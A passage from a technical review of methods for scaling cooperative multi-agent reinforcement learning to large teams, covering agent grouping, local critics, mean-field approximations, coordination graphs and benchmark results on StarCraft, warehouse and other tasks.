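2. Spectral clustering, a standard technique for dividing networks, splits the agents into groups with few links between them.
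3. The algorithm tries each number of groups in a preset range, usually from two to between three and five. It keeps the number with the best silhouette score, which is high when agents are close to their own group and far from the nearest other group.
4. The new groups replace the old ones only if the share of agents that would change groups exceeds a threshold. The threshold is 60% on SMAC, so at least four of five Marines would have to move.

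Liu and Li give a proof that the groups settle after a limited number of changes, but it compares the old and new groups with each agent's state unchanged. The proof does not cover training, where agents keep moving and learning, which can change the distances between them.

HYGMA keeps QMIX's ordinary mixer, with one input per agent, and uses the groups only to change the information that goes into each agent's value. The members of a group share their observations through a hypergraph, a graph in which one link can join any number of points instead of just two, so a single link represents a whole group. A network turns the shared observations into a vector $h_i$, and each agent's value is then $Q_i(h_i, a_i)$, with the agent's own history as a further input.

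The published formula also includes attention weights, computed by a softmax over the groups that an agent belongs to. Each agent belongs to only one group, so its weight is always 1 and the attention, as written, has no effect.

Sharing observations requires communication during execution, but Liu and Li still call the execution decentralised because no agent needs the full state. Grouping reduces the number of messages. If every agent in a team of eighty messages every other agent, they send 6,320 messages, compared with 1,520 if they are split into four equal groups and message only their own group. With a fixed number of groups, the total still grows quadratically with team size.

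On SMAC, HYGMA won nearly all battles with three agents, about 95% with five and about 90% with eight. GoMARL eventually matched it with three agents but learned more slowly. HYGMA had an advantage in this comparison because agents in the QMIX-based methods it beat act without sharing observations.

HYGMA is also larger than QMIX. Liu and Li point out that the two mixers are the same size, but HYGMA's hypergraph network adds three to six times as many parameters as the mixer contains, and training takes about 36% longer. In a test with five Marines, a version of HYGMA that put every agent in one group levelled off at a lower win rate than the version with separate groups. This suggests that sharing with everyone can be worse than sharing within groups, at least in a team of five.

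A version of HYGMA that learns action probabilities directly, without QMIX's mixer, was tested with up to ten agents. In a traffic task with up to ten cars, it avoided all collisions in 99.2% of episodes, slightly below the 99.9% for MAGIC, a communication method. It needed 569 training epochs, while MAGIC needed 819.

### When changing groups unsettles learning

If groups change during training, the same input to a mixer or critic can come to represent different agents. *HySTAR* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this structural target drift. It can happen in StarCraft when a unit dies and the remaining groups merge or split.

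They address this by fixing the groups before training, without trying to find good ones. Each agent's group consists of itself and the next $k$ agents by number, wrapping round from the last agent to the first. With $k = 2$, 27 Marines form 27 overlapping groups of three. The algorithm learns a value for each pair of neighbours from both agents' actions, and uses these values to divide a shared advantage among the agents. The agents train with MAPPO, and attention lets each agent use all its teammates' histories when it acts.

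On 27m_vs_30m, HySTAR won 100% of battles, MAPPO 93.8%, HYGMA 90.0% and QMIX 39.1%. This is one of the few results for learned groups in teams of more than 20 agents. HYGMA did no better than MAPPO, which doesn't use groups.

HySTAR also differs from HYGMA in its agent networks and its way of assigning credit, so the result doesn't show that changing groups caused HYGMA's losses. The Multi-Agent Transformer reached a 100% win rate without any groups, and Hu and colleagues had already done so with a better-tuned QMIX. The idea that changing groups hurts performance does fit VAST's results in Battle, where fixed groups beat random ones that changed at every step.

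### Groups with leaders and graphs

Several methods use groups mainly to decide which agents should exchange information. In *Self-Organized Group for Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Shao, Lou and colleagues, 2022), the team elects some of its agents as conductors every $T$ time steps. The other agents communicate only with their conductor, which summarises the messages and sends the summary back to its group. Shao and colleagues designed the method for teams whose size changes after training.

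Conductors also keep the number of messages low. In a team of 80 agents with four conductors, the 76 followers would each send one message and receive one, for a total of 152. With a fixed number of conductors, the total grows linearly with team size. But each conductor's summary then has to cover more followers, so some detail may be lost.

*Interference-Aware K-Step Reachable Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) also forms groups around leaders, but accounts for walls and other obstacles by letting agents communicate only if they can reach each other within $K$ steps. Two warehouse robots on opposite sides of a long shelf, for example, may be a metre apart but need twenty steps to meet. The method counts a distance as longer where enemies or other agents are likely to get in the way. Within each group, it uses QMIX's value decomposition.

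Cheng and colleagues tested it on StarCraft maps with mazes and dense obstacles, where the trained teams fought each other. They report a win-rate advantage of 4.6 to 31.6 times over six other methods. QMIX and MAPPO, two of the six, had no communication, so comparisons with them do not isolate the benefit of choosing the right partners.

Duan and colleagues combine groups with links between pairs of agents in their *group-aware coordination graph*. An attention network uses current observations to estimate how strongly each pair should interact. Another network groups agents with similar observations over the last few steps. The algorithm samples the strengths of all the links from a joint distribution in which strengths within a group rise and fall together. The agents exchange messages over these links, and QMIX's mixer combines their values.

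The designer has to choose the number of groups and the length of the history. With eight agents, two groups worked better than none, four or eight, and a history of ten steps worked better than one, five or twenty. The method is also hard to scale because it relates every possible link between agents to every other link, which takes $n^4$ entries per time step, or 10,000 for ten agents and 41 million for eighty. Duan and colleagues found that graphics cards handle this calculation quickly, but their largest team had ten agents.

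### Grouping by unit type

*GHQ* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) groups agents by what their actions apply to. In the paper's battles, Marines attack enemies and Medivacs heal teammates, so there are two groups. Each group has its own agent network and QMIX mixer.

No further mixer combines the group values. Each group learns separately from the team's shared reward and treats the other group as part of the environment. This saves computation, but as in independent learning, each group's environment changes while the other learns. To counter this, an extra training objective makes each group's behaviour more informative about the other's. Yu and colleagues state that the groups reach the same best policy as a fully combined value would, but they do not prove this for groups that learn at the same time.

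GHQ was tested on new StarCraft maps with up to 19 agents. The table shows average win rates on four of these maps after 5 million training steps, including those of two role-based methods, RODE and ROMA.

| Team | Enemy Marines | GHQ | Tuned QMIX | QMIX | RODE | ROMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 Marines, 2 Medivacs | 15 | 87% | 92% | 82% | 72% | 6% |
| 8 Marines, 3 Medivacs | 21 | 78% | 64% | 40% | 1% | 0% |
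| 8 Marines, 4 Medivacs | 23 | 62% | 60% | 17% | 1% | 0% |
| 12 Marines, 4 Medivacs | 30 | 48% | 38% | 2% | 0% | 0% |

GHQ's advantage over tuned QMIX is uncertain. Yu and colleagues ran each method five times, then used its average and standard deviation to generate 500 artificial results, which they tested for significance. Testing that many artificial results makes almost any difference look significant. A standard t-test using the actual five runs per method gives a p-value of about 0.12 for the team of 16, so the ten-point gap could easily be due to chance.

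In their tests with Marines alone, tuned QMIX won about half its battles with 12 Marines against 15, 16 against 20, and 24 against 30. The enemy had 25% more units in all three cases, so doubling the team from 12 to 24 did not make QMIX less successful. With 26 Marines against 30, it won every battle. The low win rates in the mixed teams therefore seem to have more to do with coordinating Marines and Medivacs than with the number of agents.

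### Roles as groups

A role is a way of behaving that several agents can share, and an agent can switch roles during an episode. ROMA gives each agent a role vector, from which a hypernetwork produces weights for that agent's network. Extra training objectives make the roles distinct and recognisable from behaviour. RODE divides the possible actions among the roles. A role selector assigns each agent a role for several steps, during which the agent chooses only from that role's actions.

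The results in the table do not show roles helping large teams, though in principle they should, by giving each agent fewer options to explore. RODE won 100% of battles on MMM2 and ROMA won 64%, but both won almost none or none with 11 or more agents. Training time and settings may be part of the reason, since ROMA normally trains for 20 million steps, four times as long as here, and RODE depends on several settings for forming its roles. Even so, ordinary QMIX did better than both with the same amount of training.

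Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Transfer Role Assignment Across Team Sizes*, put the roles in the mixer instead:

$$Q_{tot} = b + \sum_{k=1}^{K} u_k\, \sigma\!\Big(b_k + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_{ik} Q_i\Big), \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_{ik} = 1$$

Here $K$ is the number of roles, $w_{ik} \ge 0$ is agent $i$'s share of role $k$, $u_k \ge 0$ is the weight of that role in the team value, and $\sigma$ is an increasing function. This is QMIX's mixer with its hidden units treated as roles, except that the shares $w_{ik}$ come from each agent's own observation instead of the full state, so the same network can compute them for a new teammate.

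Since the shares of each role sum to 1, the average share is $1/N$. Growing the team from three agents to nine reduces it from 0.33 to 0.11, so each agent's learning signal shrinks unless the rest of the mixer makes up for it.

Nguyen and colleagues also trained half of the roles to predict rewards over different lengths of time. Attacking, for example, brings rewards sooner than guarding a camp does.

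The researchers trained small teams first, partly on expert demonstrations, and then continued training with larger ones. In a predator-prey game where some agents had to guard camps, they moved from four agents to eight. With three camps to guard, their method found the best strategy and QMIX did not. In StarCraft battles with buildings to defend, they went from three Marines to five and then nine, and their method beat QMIX, ROMA and DyMA-CL. DyMA-CL also carries agent networks over to larger teams but has no role-based mixer, so the earlier training alone doesn't explain the result. With nine Marines, the method learned nothing unless some roles had to predict rewards over different periods.

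Nguyen and colleagues also combined their mixer with ROMA, which then learned faster on MMM2. With ROMA alone, once some agents had died, the survivors learned to hide in a corner until the episode ended, which produced long recordings with little to learn from. MMM2's team of ten agents was the largest in the study, although the study's stated aim was to make large teams easier to train.

### How the methods compare

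The table includes VAST and SCoUT, the method of Vora and colleagues, because they are the only methods here with results for forty or more agents. VAST's 800-agent test was a game with a single time step, and its largest test with longer episodes had 80 agents. HYGMA's figure includes the later test by Luo and colleagues, and the figures for ROMA and RODE come from tests by Yu and colleagues.

| Method | What sets the number of groups | Do groups change? | Communication when acting | Largest team |
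|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAST | Designer sets a maximum | Every step, except with fixed groups | No | 800 |
| SCoUT | Designer | Every ten steps | Yes | 100 |
| GoMARL | Learned from mixing weights | During training, until they settle | No | 10 |
| HYGMA | Clustering score, within a preset range | During training | Yes, within groups | 27 |
| HySTAR | One group per agent | No | Yes, with all teammates | 27 |
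| Group-aware coordination graph | Designer | As recent observations change | Yes | 10 |
| GHQ | Unit types | No | No | 19 |
| ROMA | No set number, since roles are vectors | With the situation | No | 18 |
| RODE | Settings for forming roles | Every few steps | No | 18 |
| Role-based mixer | Designer | Shares change every step | No | 10 |

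## Training on local information only

A central critic or mixer takes input from every agent during training, even from warehouse robots that never cross paths. If an agent affects only a few others, its training signal can leave out the rest. That shortens the critic's input and removes some cross-agent noise, as partial reward decoupling does (see "How teammates' randomness hides each agent's contribution"). However, it is hard to know which teammates an agent can safely ignore.

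### How influence fades with distance

*Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems* (Qu, Wierman and Li, 2019) gives a condition under which ignoring distant agents is safe. The agents are nodes in a graph, and links connect agents that affect each other directly. An agent's next state depends only on its own action, its current state and its neighbours' current states. Each agent earns its own reward, and the team's reward is the average of these rewards.

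Let $U_i(s, \mathbf{a})$ be the discounted reward that agent $i$ itself can expect after a joint action. Compare two situations that are identical within $\kappa$ links of agent $i$ but differ further away. Influence decays exponentially if, for some constant $c$ and some rate $\rho$ below 1,

$$|U_i(s, \mathbf{a}) - U_i(s', \mathbf{a}')| \le c\,\rho^{\kappa+1}$$

Discounting alone guarantees this with $\rho = \gamma$, for two reasons:

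1. Effects travel at most one link per time step, so an agent more than $\kappa$ links away cannot change agent $i$'s reward before step $\kappa + 1$.
2. If rewards lie between 0 and $\bar r$, everything agent $i$ earns from that step onwards is worth at most $\bar r\,\gamma^{\kappa+1}/(1-\gamma)$.

This guarantee can be weak. With a discount factor of 0.9, the limit falls to 1% of its starting size after 44 links. With 0.99, it takes 459 links, which is more than most warehouses have. The limit falls faster when the effect of the starting situation on each agent shrinks by a factor $\mu$ per step, because the rate becomes $\rho = \gamma\mu$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\mu = 0.5$, seven links are enough.

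A critic that uses only information from the agents within $\kappa$ links is then wrong by at most $c\,\rho^{\kappa+1}$. Qu and colleagues train one such critic per agent, and each agent's policy update uses only the critics within $\kappa$ links. The number of cases to learn grows exponentially with the size of the neighbourhood instead of the team. With $\kappa = 2$, a neighbourhood has at most five robots along a single aisle and 13 on an open grid, however many robots the warehouse has. But if every robot competes for the same packing station, every pair has a link, so the neighbourhood is the whole team and the number of cases again grows exponentially with team size.

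The method also needs a separate reward for each agent, which a task with one shared reward does not provide. Training is guaranteed only to approach a point where small policy changes no longer help, and that may not be the best policy. *Global Convergence of Localized Policy Iteration in Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) bounds the gap between the learned policy and the best centralized policy, using a slower, polynomial form of decay. When the goal is long-run average reward, no discount factor weakens distant effects, so *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* (2026) relies on an additional condition to get exponential decay.

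### Two buttons far apart

Distance on the graph can differ from physical distance. *GTDE* (Li, Wang and Xu, 2025) describes an environment with many agents and two buttons far apart, where agents earn a reward only when they press both buttons at once. The agent nearest each button needs information about the agent nearest the other, even though many other agents are closer to it.

If each critic saw only agents within a few metres, its input would be the same whether or not another agent was pressing the other button, so the reward would appear random. The theory of decaying influence still applies if the graph has a link between these two agents, but a designer who draws links by physical distance would leave that link out.

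### Learning whose observations a critic needs

Li and colleagues let the agents learn the links. Their method, grouped training with decentralised execution (GTDE), works as follows at each time step:

1. A network takes in agent $i$'s history and outputs one probability for every agent in the team.
2. The algorithm uses these probabilities to draw a yes or no for each possible link. It uses a smooth approximation of the random draw, called Gumbel-Sigmoid, so that training can adjust the probabilities.
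3. Agent $i$'s critic combines its own history with those of the linked agents, either by adding them up or by weighting them with attention.
4. The critic's estimate guides the update to agent $i$'s policy, which uses only the agent's own history.

GTDE is equivalent to independent learning when no agents are linked, and to training with a central critic when all of them are. Links can be one-way and can change at every step. Unlike most of the methods under "Learning which agents belong together", GTDE doesn't need the number of groups to be set in advance.

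Li and colleagues apply GTDE only to actor-critic methods because a value-based method must compute each agent's value from the same information in training and execution. An actor-critic agent does not need its critic after training, so the critic can use teammates' histories. A QMIX agent still needs its agent values to choose actions, and a network that had learned to use teammates' histories would lack those inputs when the agent acted alone. QMIX's mixer, however, is used only in training, so it could in principle use learned links.

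The first test was SMACv2 with 20 agents against 20 enemies. For this test, the GTDE critic used attention. The table shows win rates for the game's three army types and includes results for versions of GTDE with other links.

| Method | Zerg | Terran | Protoss | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTDE, learned links | 53.4% | 48.4% | 38.8% | 46.9% |
| GTDE, all links | 50.3% | 46.5% | 39.1% | 45.3% |
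| GTDE, fixed links | 49.3% | 42.2% | 32.5% | 41.3% |
| GTDE, random links | 46.4% | 43.5% | 32.8% | 40.9% |
| MAPPO | 50.6% | 45.3% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| IPPO | 40.8% | 31.3% | 17.6% | 29.9% |

GTDE beat MAPPO by six percentage points on average, but linking all the agents gave almost the same result as learning the links. Most of the gain over MAPPO may therefore come from the critic's architecture. With learned links, each critic used information from an average of only 4.9 living agents out of 20, and did better than with random links. With five or ten agents per side, all the algorithms performed about equally well.

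The second test, Battle, was a grid game between two armies of 64 agents, trained by playing against themselves. (It differs from the Battle task used to test VAST.) GTDE's critic added up the linked agents' information, so its input did not get longer with more links. GTDE was compared with independent actor-critic learning and MAAC, which has a central critic with attention. MAAC's critic took in 877 numbers from each of 64 agents, or 56,128 in total, with a network of the same size. GTDE won every battle against both methods.

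It also won 94.5% of battles against the version with all links, so learned links seem to matter more here than on SMACv2. But a win rate can exaggerate the difference, because a small advantage per agent may decide nearly every battle between large armies.

In Gather, 495 agents look for food and can kill each other, so the game is not purely cooperative. MAAC could not train because it needed too much graphics memory. GTDE earned 382% more reward than independent learning, but only 11.6% more than a version of GTDE with all agents linked. That version trained without running out of memory, so MAAC failed because of how its critic handles information, and a central critic with a more compact input can still work with 495 agents.

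GTDE's critics used information from about 12 of 64 agents in Battle and 104 of 495 in Gather. Including the SMACv2 figure, the share ranged from 19% to 25% of the team. If each agent depended on a fixed number of others, this share should fall as the team grows. The three games differ in too many ways to settle whether it does, but the learned groups in the largest team were not small. The link network also has one output per agent, which makes it hard to add teammates.

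### Replacing neighbours with their average

Another way to shorten the input is to summarise the neighbours instead of choosing among them. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2018), in *Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced this approach, which borrows from the physics of large numbers of particles. They assume that an agent's value is an average over pairs, and then replace the neighbours' separate actions with their average action $\bar a_i$:

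$$Q_i(s, \mathbf{a}) = \frac{1}{|N_i|}\sum_{k \in N_i} Q_i(s, a_i, a_k) \approx Q_i(s, a_i, \bar a_i)$$

where $N_i$ is the set of agent $i$'s neighbours. With a finite list of actions, $\bar a_i$ is just the share of neighbours that chose each one. A robot with 50 neighbours and five actions per neighbour would face $5^{50}$ combinations, but only 316,251 possible averages.

Yang and colleagues justify the second step with a Taylor expansion. The neighbours' deviations from their average add up to zero, so the first-order term disappears, leaving a bounded second-order term. The more serious loss comes from treating neighbours as interchangeable. If one of a robot's four neighbours moves east, the average action is the same whether that neighbour is on the robot's west side, where the two may collide, or on its east side, where the neighbour is moving out of the way.

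An agent's average depends on its neighbours' choices, which depend on their own averages. The Q-learning version breaks this circle by drawing new actions based on the previous averages, then updating the averages. When choosing an action, each agent therefore needs to know roughly what its neighbours are doing. In the actor-critic version, only the critic needs the average.

The convergence proof shows that agents with their own rewards reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing its policy alone. For a team, this can be a poor result. In the shelf example, both robots waiting is an equilibrium, because a robot that lifts alone brings the team a penalty of 12. The proof rules out such equilibria by assuming that every equilibrium met in training is either the best outcome for everyone or a saddle point. Yang and colleagues call this a strong constraint but found that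 learning could converge without it.

Two of their three test tasks suit the method unusually well. In Gaussian squeeze, which Phan and colleagues later used to test VAST, the reward depends only on the total of the agents' actions. In the Ising model, a model of magnetism, each agent picks up or down and gets a higher reward when its neighbours pick the same, so the average of their actions is all it needs to know about them. The third task was a battle game, where agents trained with mean-field learning won more often than agents trained with the competing methods.

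Later work applies the idea to whole populations. In mean-field control, as *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it, similar agents all follow one policy, and the algorithm learns the policy that is best for the whole population. It tracks the share of agents in each state, not which agents are there. Mean-field control is closer to a team with a shared reward than the original method is. *Mean-Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) combines it with decaying influence, so that each part of a network needs information only about nearby parts.

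Other extensions require the agents or the algorithm to know less. *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a version for agents that must estimate the average because they cannot observe it exactly. When each agent has many possible states, even a list of the share of agents in each state becomes too long. *Towards Scaling Reinforcement Learning to Massive Populations* (Makkar, Unger and colleagues, 2026) learns a shorter summary of the population from recorded data and proves that it can lead to a near-optimal policy. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) extends offline mean-field learning to thousands of agents.

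### Coordination graphs

A coordination graph keeps track of which agents interact. Following *Deep Implicit Coordination Graphs for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the team value is a sum over agents and over the set $\mathcal{E}$ of linked pairs:

$$Q_{tot}(s, \mathbf{a}) = \sum_i f_i(a_i \mid s) + \sum_{\{i,j\} \in \mathcal{E}} f_{ij}(a_i, a_j \mid s)$$

Without links, the method is equivalent to VDN. Each link adds a payoff table for two agents, so one link between the two robots in the shelf example is enough to represent their rewards exactly.

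The robots then have to exchange messages to find the best joint action. Robot 1 sends robot 2 the best total they can reach for each of robot 2's actions. In the shelf example, that total is 8 if robot 2 lifts and 0 if it waits or leaves, so robot 2 lifts. Robot 2 sends the same kind of message back. In a larger graph, each agent adds the messages from its other neighbours before passing one on, and the agents repeat this for several rounds. *Deep Coordination Graphs* (2019) uses this procedure with payoff tables produced by neural networks.

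Sparse graphs require less computation. A chain of thirty robots with five actions each has 29 links and 725 pair payoffs, while linking every pair gives 435 links and 10,875 payoffs. Variable elimination, an exact search method, can also be practical on a sparse graph. Cui, Tahir and colleagues (2022) explain in *A Survey on Large-Population Systems and Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that the computation it requires grows exponentially with the largest number of interactions between agents instead of the number of agents.

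The designer usually has to supply the graph, although some methods learn it. *Deep Implicit Coordination Graphs* uses attention to set the strength of each link. *Non-Linear Coordination Graphs* (2022) cites two methods, CASEC and SOP-CG, that learn sparse graphs and adapt them to the situation. *Action-Graph Policies* (2026) proves that pair payoffs, even on a complete graph, are not enough for some cooperative tasks, such as one where a reward appears only when three robots all lift. Payoffs defined over larger groups can represent such rewards, but the payoff tables grow exponentially with group size.

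In 2022, Cui and colleagues found that most experiments with graph-based methods still used small systems. One exception, a planning method that reuses solutions to smaller problems, showed promising results with up to 1,000 agents.

### Spreading rewards over a graph

A graph can also determine how much of each reward counts towards each agent's training. Rashwan, Briggs and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Value Functions for Graph-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define a vector with one value per agent, called the diffusion value function:

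$$\mathbf{V}(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \Gamma^{t+1} \mathbf{R}_t\Big], \qquad \Gamma = \gamma A D^{-1}$$

Here $\mathbf{R}_t$ lists the agents' rewards at step $t$. The matrix $A$ has a 1 wherever an agent influences another agent or itself, and $D$ gives the number of agents that influence each agent. Multiplying by $\Gamma$ divides each agent's reward equally among the agents that influence it, then discounts it.

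Suppose three robots stand in a row, each influencing itself and the robots next to it, and robot 1 earns 12. Before discounting, if the reward comes immediately, robots 1 and 2 get 6 each and robot 3 gets nothing. If it comes one step later, those shares are split again in the same way, and the robots get 5, 5 and 2. Robot 3 gets some credit because it had time to affect robot 1 through robot 2.

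The credits always add up to the original reward, so the average of the agents' values equals the team's discounted value. If a new set of policies raises some agents' values and lowers none, the team's value rises too. But an agent may lower a teammate's value by raising its own, so the method does not guarantee the best joint policy.

Rashwan and colleagues tested this in a game where firefighters protect houses from fires that spread between neighbours. A lower fire level is better. All versions used the same policy network and differed only in the critic.

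| What the critic predicts | Average fire level |
|---|---|
| Diffused rewards | 2.637 |
| Rewards of the agent and its direct neighbours | 2.713 |
| The agent's own reward | 2.964 |
| The whole team's reward | 2.983 |
| No critic | 3.01 |

Diffusion lowered the fire level by almost 12% compared with the whole-team critic, but a simple sum over direct neighbours achieved nearly four-fifths of that improvement. Most of the improvement therefore came from including neighbours and leaving out the rest of the team.

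The method also worked on much larger graphs. In a colouring task, each point tries to use as many colours as possible without repeating any its neighbours use. Policies trained on graphs with 5,000 points did better than the alternatives on graphs with 10,000. These are some of the largest cooperative systems in this area, but the task is very local, and the agents can exchange messages with neighbours.

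The method needs individual rewards and a known, fixed graph, so it doesn't suit robots whose neighbours change as they move. It also gives less credit for effects on distant agents, which Rashwan and colleagues acknowledge can hurt performance on tasks with long-range coordination. If every agent influences every other, all agents receive the same value and the method reduces to an ordinary central critic. The tests did not include QMIX or VDN.

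### What it can cost to split a team

In *Reachability-Certified Subteam Decomposition for Locally Interacting Multi-Agent MDPs*, Wang, Cao and Tang (2026) calculate, before any planning or training, a limit on how much a team could lose by ignoring some of its interactions. None of the learned methods above provides such a limit in advance. In their setting, a dispatcher divides the agents into fixed sub-teams of at most $L$ members. Members of a sub-team share all their information and plan together, but sub-teams do not communicate with each other.

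The calculation needs three limits for each pair: the agents' top speeds $v_i$ and $v_j$, the range $R_{ij}$ within which they can affect each other's rewards, and the largest size $\lambda_{ij}$ of their joint reward in one step. If the agents start a distance $D_{ij}$ apart, they cannot interact before step

$$\tau_{ij} = \left\lceil \frac{\max(D_{ij} - R_{ij},\, 0)}{v_i + v_j} \right\rceil$$

and the discounted reward at stake is at most

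$$q_{ij} = \frac{\lambda_{ij}\,\gamma^{\tau_{ij}}}{1-\gamma}$$

Suppose two robots start 20 metres apart, can interact within 2 metres, and each move at most 1.5 metres per step. They need at least 18/3 = 6 steps to come within range. If their joint reward is at most 1 per step and the discount factor is 0.9, then $q_{ij} = 0.9^6/0.1$, or about 5.3. For two robots that start within range, $q_{ij}$ is 10. This scheme can handle the distant buttons if the designer sets the interaction range to cover the distance between them, because the pair then counts as within range from the start.

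Let $B$ be the sum of $q_{ij}$ over all pairs that end up in different sub-teams. The team's regret, meaning how much less it earns than under the best central plan, is at most $2B$. The proof compares the real task with a simplified one that has no rewards between sub-teams:

1. Removing these rewards lowers the value of the best central plan by at most $B$.
2. In the simplified task, the sub-teams' own plans are together at least as good as that central plan.
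3. Putting the rewards back lowers the value of the sub-teams' plans by at most $B$.

The bound can become loose in large teams because the number of separated pairs grows quickly. Twenty agents in five sub-teams of four have 160 such pairs. With the same rewards and discount factor as above, $B$ is about 195 and the regret bound is about 389, even if each pair needs 20 steps to meet.

The best division by this measure is the one with the smallest $B$. Wang and colleagues compared it with other ways to form sub-teams of the same size. With four agents on a small grid, they could compute the best plans exactly. With 8 to 20 agents, each agent could choose only among four ready-made controllers. The last column shows how much more regret the alternative had than the certificate's choice, with 95% intervals.

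| Alternative rule | Four agents: reduction in regret with the certificate | 8–20 agents: extra regret of the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Random groups | 21.6% | −1.9 (−8.8 to 4.8) |
| Starting distance only | 24.1% | 10.1 (5.4 to 15.0) |
| Agents already in range | 14.8% | 4.9 (0.9 to 8.8) |
| Size of possible rewards only | 2.6% | −5.8 (−11.2 to −0.6) |
| Values from planning | – | −5.4 (−8.7 to −2.3) |

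With four agents, the certificate's advantage over the reward-size rule was too small to be conclusive. In the larger teams, it did worse than grouping by reward size alone and not clearly better than random groups. Wang and colleagues suggest that, with ready-made controllers, where agents end up matters more than how soon they can first meet. The bound held in every test, but the median regret in the larger teams was only 7% of it, so a small worst-case loss is a poor guide to the typical loss.

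An approximate method divided 100 agents into groups of up to four in about 0.05 seconds, but Wang and colleagues did not plan or train policies for a team that large. The proof of the regret bound also assumes that agents cannot affect each other's movements. Their simulated agents can pass through one another, but warehouse robots can block an aisle.

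## What benchmark comparisons show as teams grow

Most results for large teams come from researchers testing their own new method, as with VAST (see "Mixing sub-team values instead of agent values"), GTDE (see "Training on local information only") and the cloud scheduling study (see "How teammates' randomness hides each agent's contribution"). Fewer studies compare the standard methods on one task at several team sizes, and most of those use no more than 20 agents.

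*Scaling Up Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Large Agent Teams and Long-Horizon Tasks* (Geng, Pateria and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 120 papers on larger teams or longer tasks. Even in this literature, the usual test teams are small, with 2 to 27 agents in SMAC, 5 to 20 in SMACv2, 2 to 11 in simulated football and 2 or 3 in the cooking game Overcooked. Traffic control is an exception, with one test on 2,510 intersections.

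Geng and colleagues argue that the number of agents matters less than how strongly the agents depend on each other, and that this is why some benchmarks with few agents are harder than others with many. The lifting examples are consistent with this, since training thirty robots when any three can do the lift can be easier than training ten that must all act together. Geng and colleagues do not test the claim in their survey, and they note a lack of benchmarks designed for scaling.

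### Scores side by side

The table below covers four kinds of task:

- StarCraft battles. Hu and colleagues used SMAC's 27m_vs_30m. The original *SMACv2* experiments used teams of 5, 10 and 20, as did Baisero, Bhati and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing Incomplete Value Function Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.
- Warehouses in which robots earn reward only for delivering requested shelves. The results come from a 2021 study by Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, and from Allman, Thang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Warehouse Automation*.
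- Two movement tasks from Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. In Spread, $N$ agents must cover $N$ landmarks without colliding. In Pressure Plate, agents stand on plates to unlock one room after another.
- Radio links between vehicles, from Wang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for V2X Resource Allocation*. Each agent picks a channel and a transmission power for one link. A score of 0 equals random choice, and 1 equals a strong reference plan.

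Semicolons separate the team sizes. Where the table gives two step counts, the larger one is for the PPO methods. "Curve" means the study published learning curves instead of final scores. Dashes mark missing figures.

| Study | Task | Agents | Steps (millions) | Runs | QMIX | VDN | QPLEX | IPPO | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 27m_vs_30m, tuned | 27 | – | 3–6 | 100% | 100% | 100% | – | – |
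| *SMACv2* | SMACv2 | 5; 10; 20 | 10 | 3 | curve | – | curve | curve | curve |
| Baisero and colleagues | SMACv2 | 5; 10; 20 | 10 | 5 | curve | curve | curve | – | – |
| Papoudakis and colleagues | Warehouse, tiny map | 2; 4 | 4 or 40 | 5 | 0.14; 0.30 | 0.12; 0.80 | – | 20.2; 31.8 | 21.2; 49.4 |
| Papoudakis and colleagues | Warehouse, small map | 4 | 4 or 40 | 5 | 0.06 | 0.18 | – | 19.8 | 27.0 |
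| Allman and colleagues | Warehouse, growing map | 2; 4; 6 | 20; 30; 40 | – | 3.25; 2.10; 1.45 | – | – | 0.38; –; – | – |
| Papadopoulos and colleagues | Spread | 4; 5; 8 | 10 | 5 | −1,278; −2,531; −6,414 | – | −767; −1,801; −13,260 | – | −971; −1,910; −5,926 |
| Papadopoulos and colleagues | Pressure Plate | 4; 6 | 20 | 5 | −211; −3,462 | – | −652; −5,184 | – | −136; −494 |
| Wang and colleagues | Radio links | 4; 8; 16 | 1.5 or 10 | 5 | 0.86; 0.58; 0.38 | 0.88; 0.70; 0.35 | – | 0.95; 0.92; 0.85 | 0.95; 0.92; 0.84 |

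The 0.38 for IPPO in the growing warehouse comes from a run of only 5 million steps.

### StarCraft with up to 27 units

QMIX's published win rates on 27m_vs_30m range from 39% in the HySTAR tests to 100% after tuning by Hu and colleagues. Tuned versions of VDN and QPLEX also win every battle, so results on this map can no longer distinguish good methods from each other.

Agents can also win on SMAC's two largest maps, 27m_vs_30m and bane_vs_bane, with little reaction to events. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues trained agents that saw only their own identification number and the time step. On 27m_vs_30m, these agents still won often with both MAPPO and QMIX, though less often than agents with normal observations. On bane_vs_bane, with 24 units, MAPPO did equally well with and without normal observations. Every battle on a SMAC map starts with the same units in the same places, so a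 team can memorise a sequence of moves. The two maps are therefore weak tests of how well large teams coordinate.

Ellis and colleagues found no real change in difficulty on SMACv2's randomised maps as teams grew from 5 to 20 agents. Agents without observations fail on all of these maps. QMIX generally did as well as MAPPO or better, and clearly beat it in one of the 20-agent battles. MAPPO was still improving on the 20-agent maps when training stopped, so a longer run might have closed the gap. IPPO and MAPPO performed almost identically, although Li and colleagues later found MAPPO 11 percentage points ahead with 20 agents.

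The enemy army grows with the team in these battles. A win rate that stays steady as teams grow shows that the agents keep up with the game's built-in opponent, which may itself play better or worse with a larger army. All methods won very few battles when 20 agents faced 23 enemies. But those agents were outnumbered by 15%, compared with 10% when 10 agents face 11, so the larger battle is harder for reasons other than team size.

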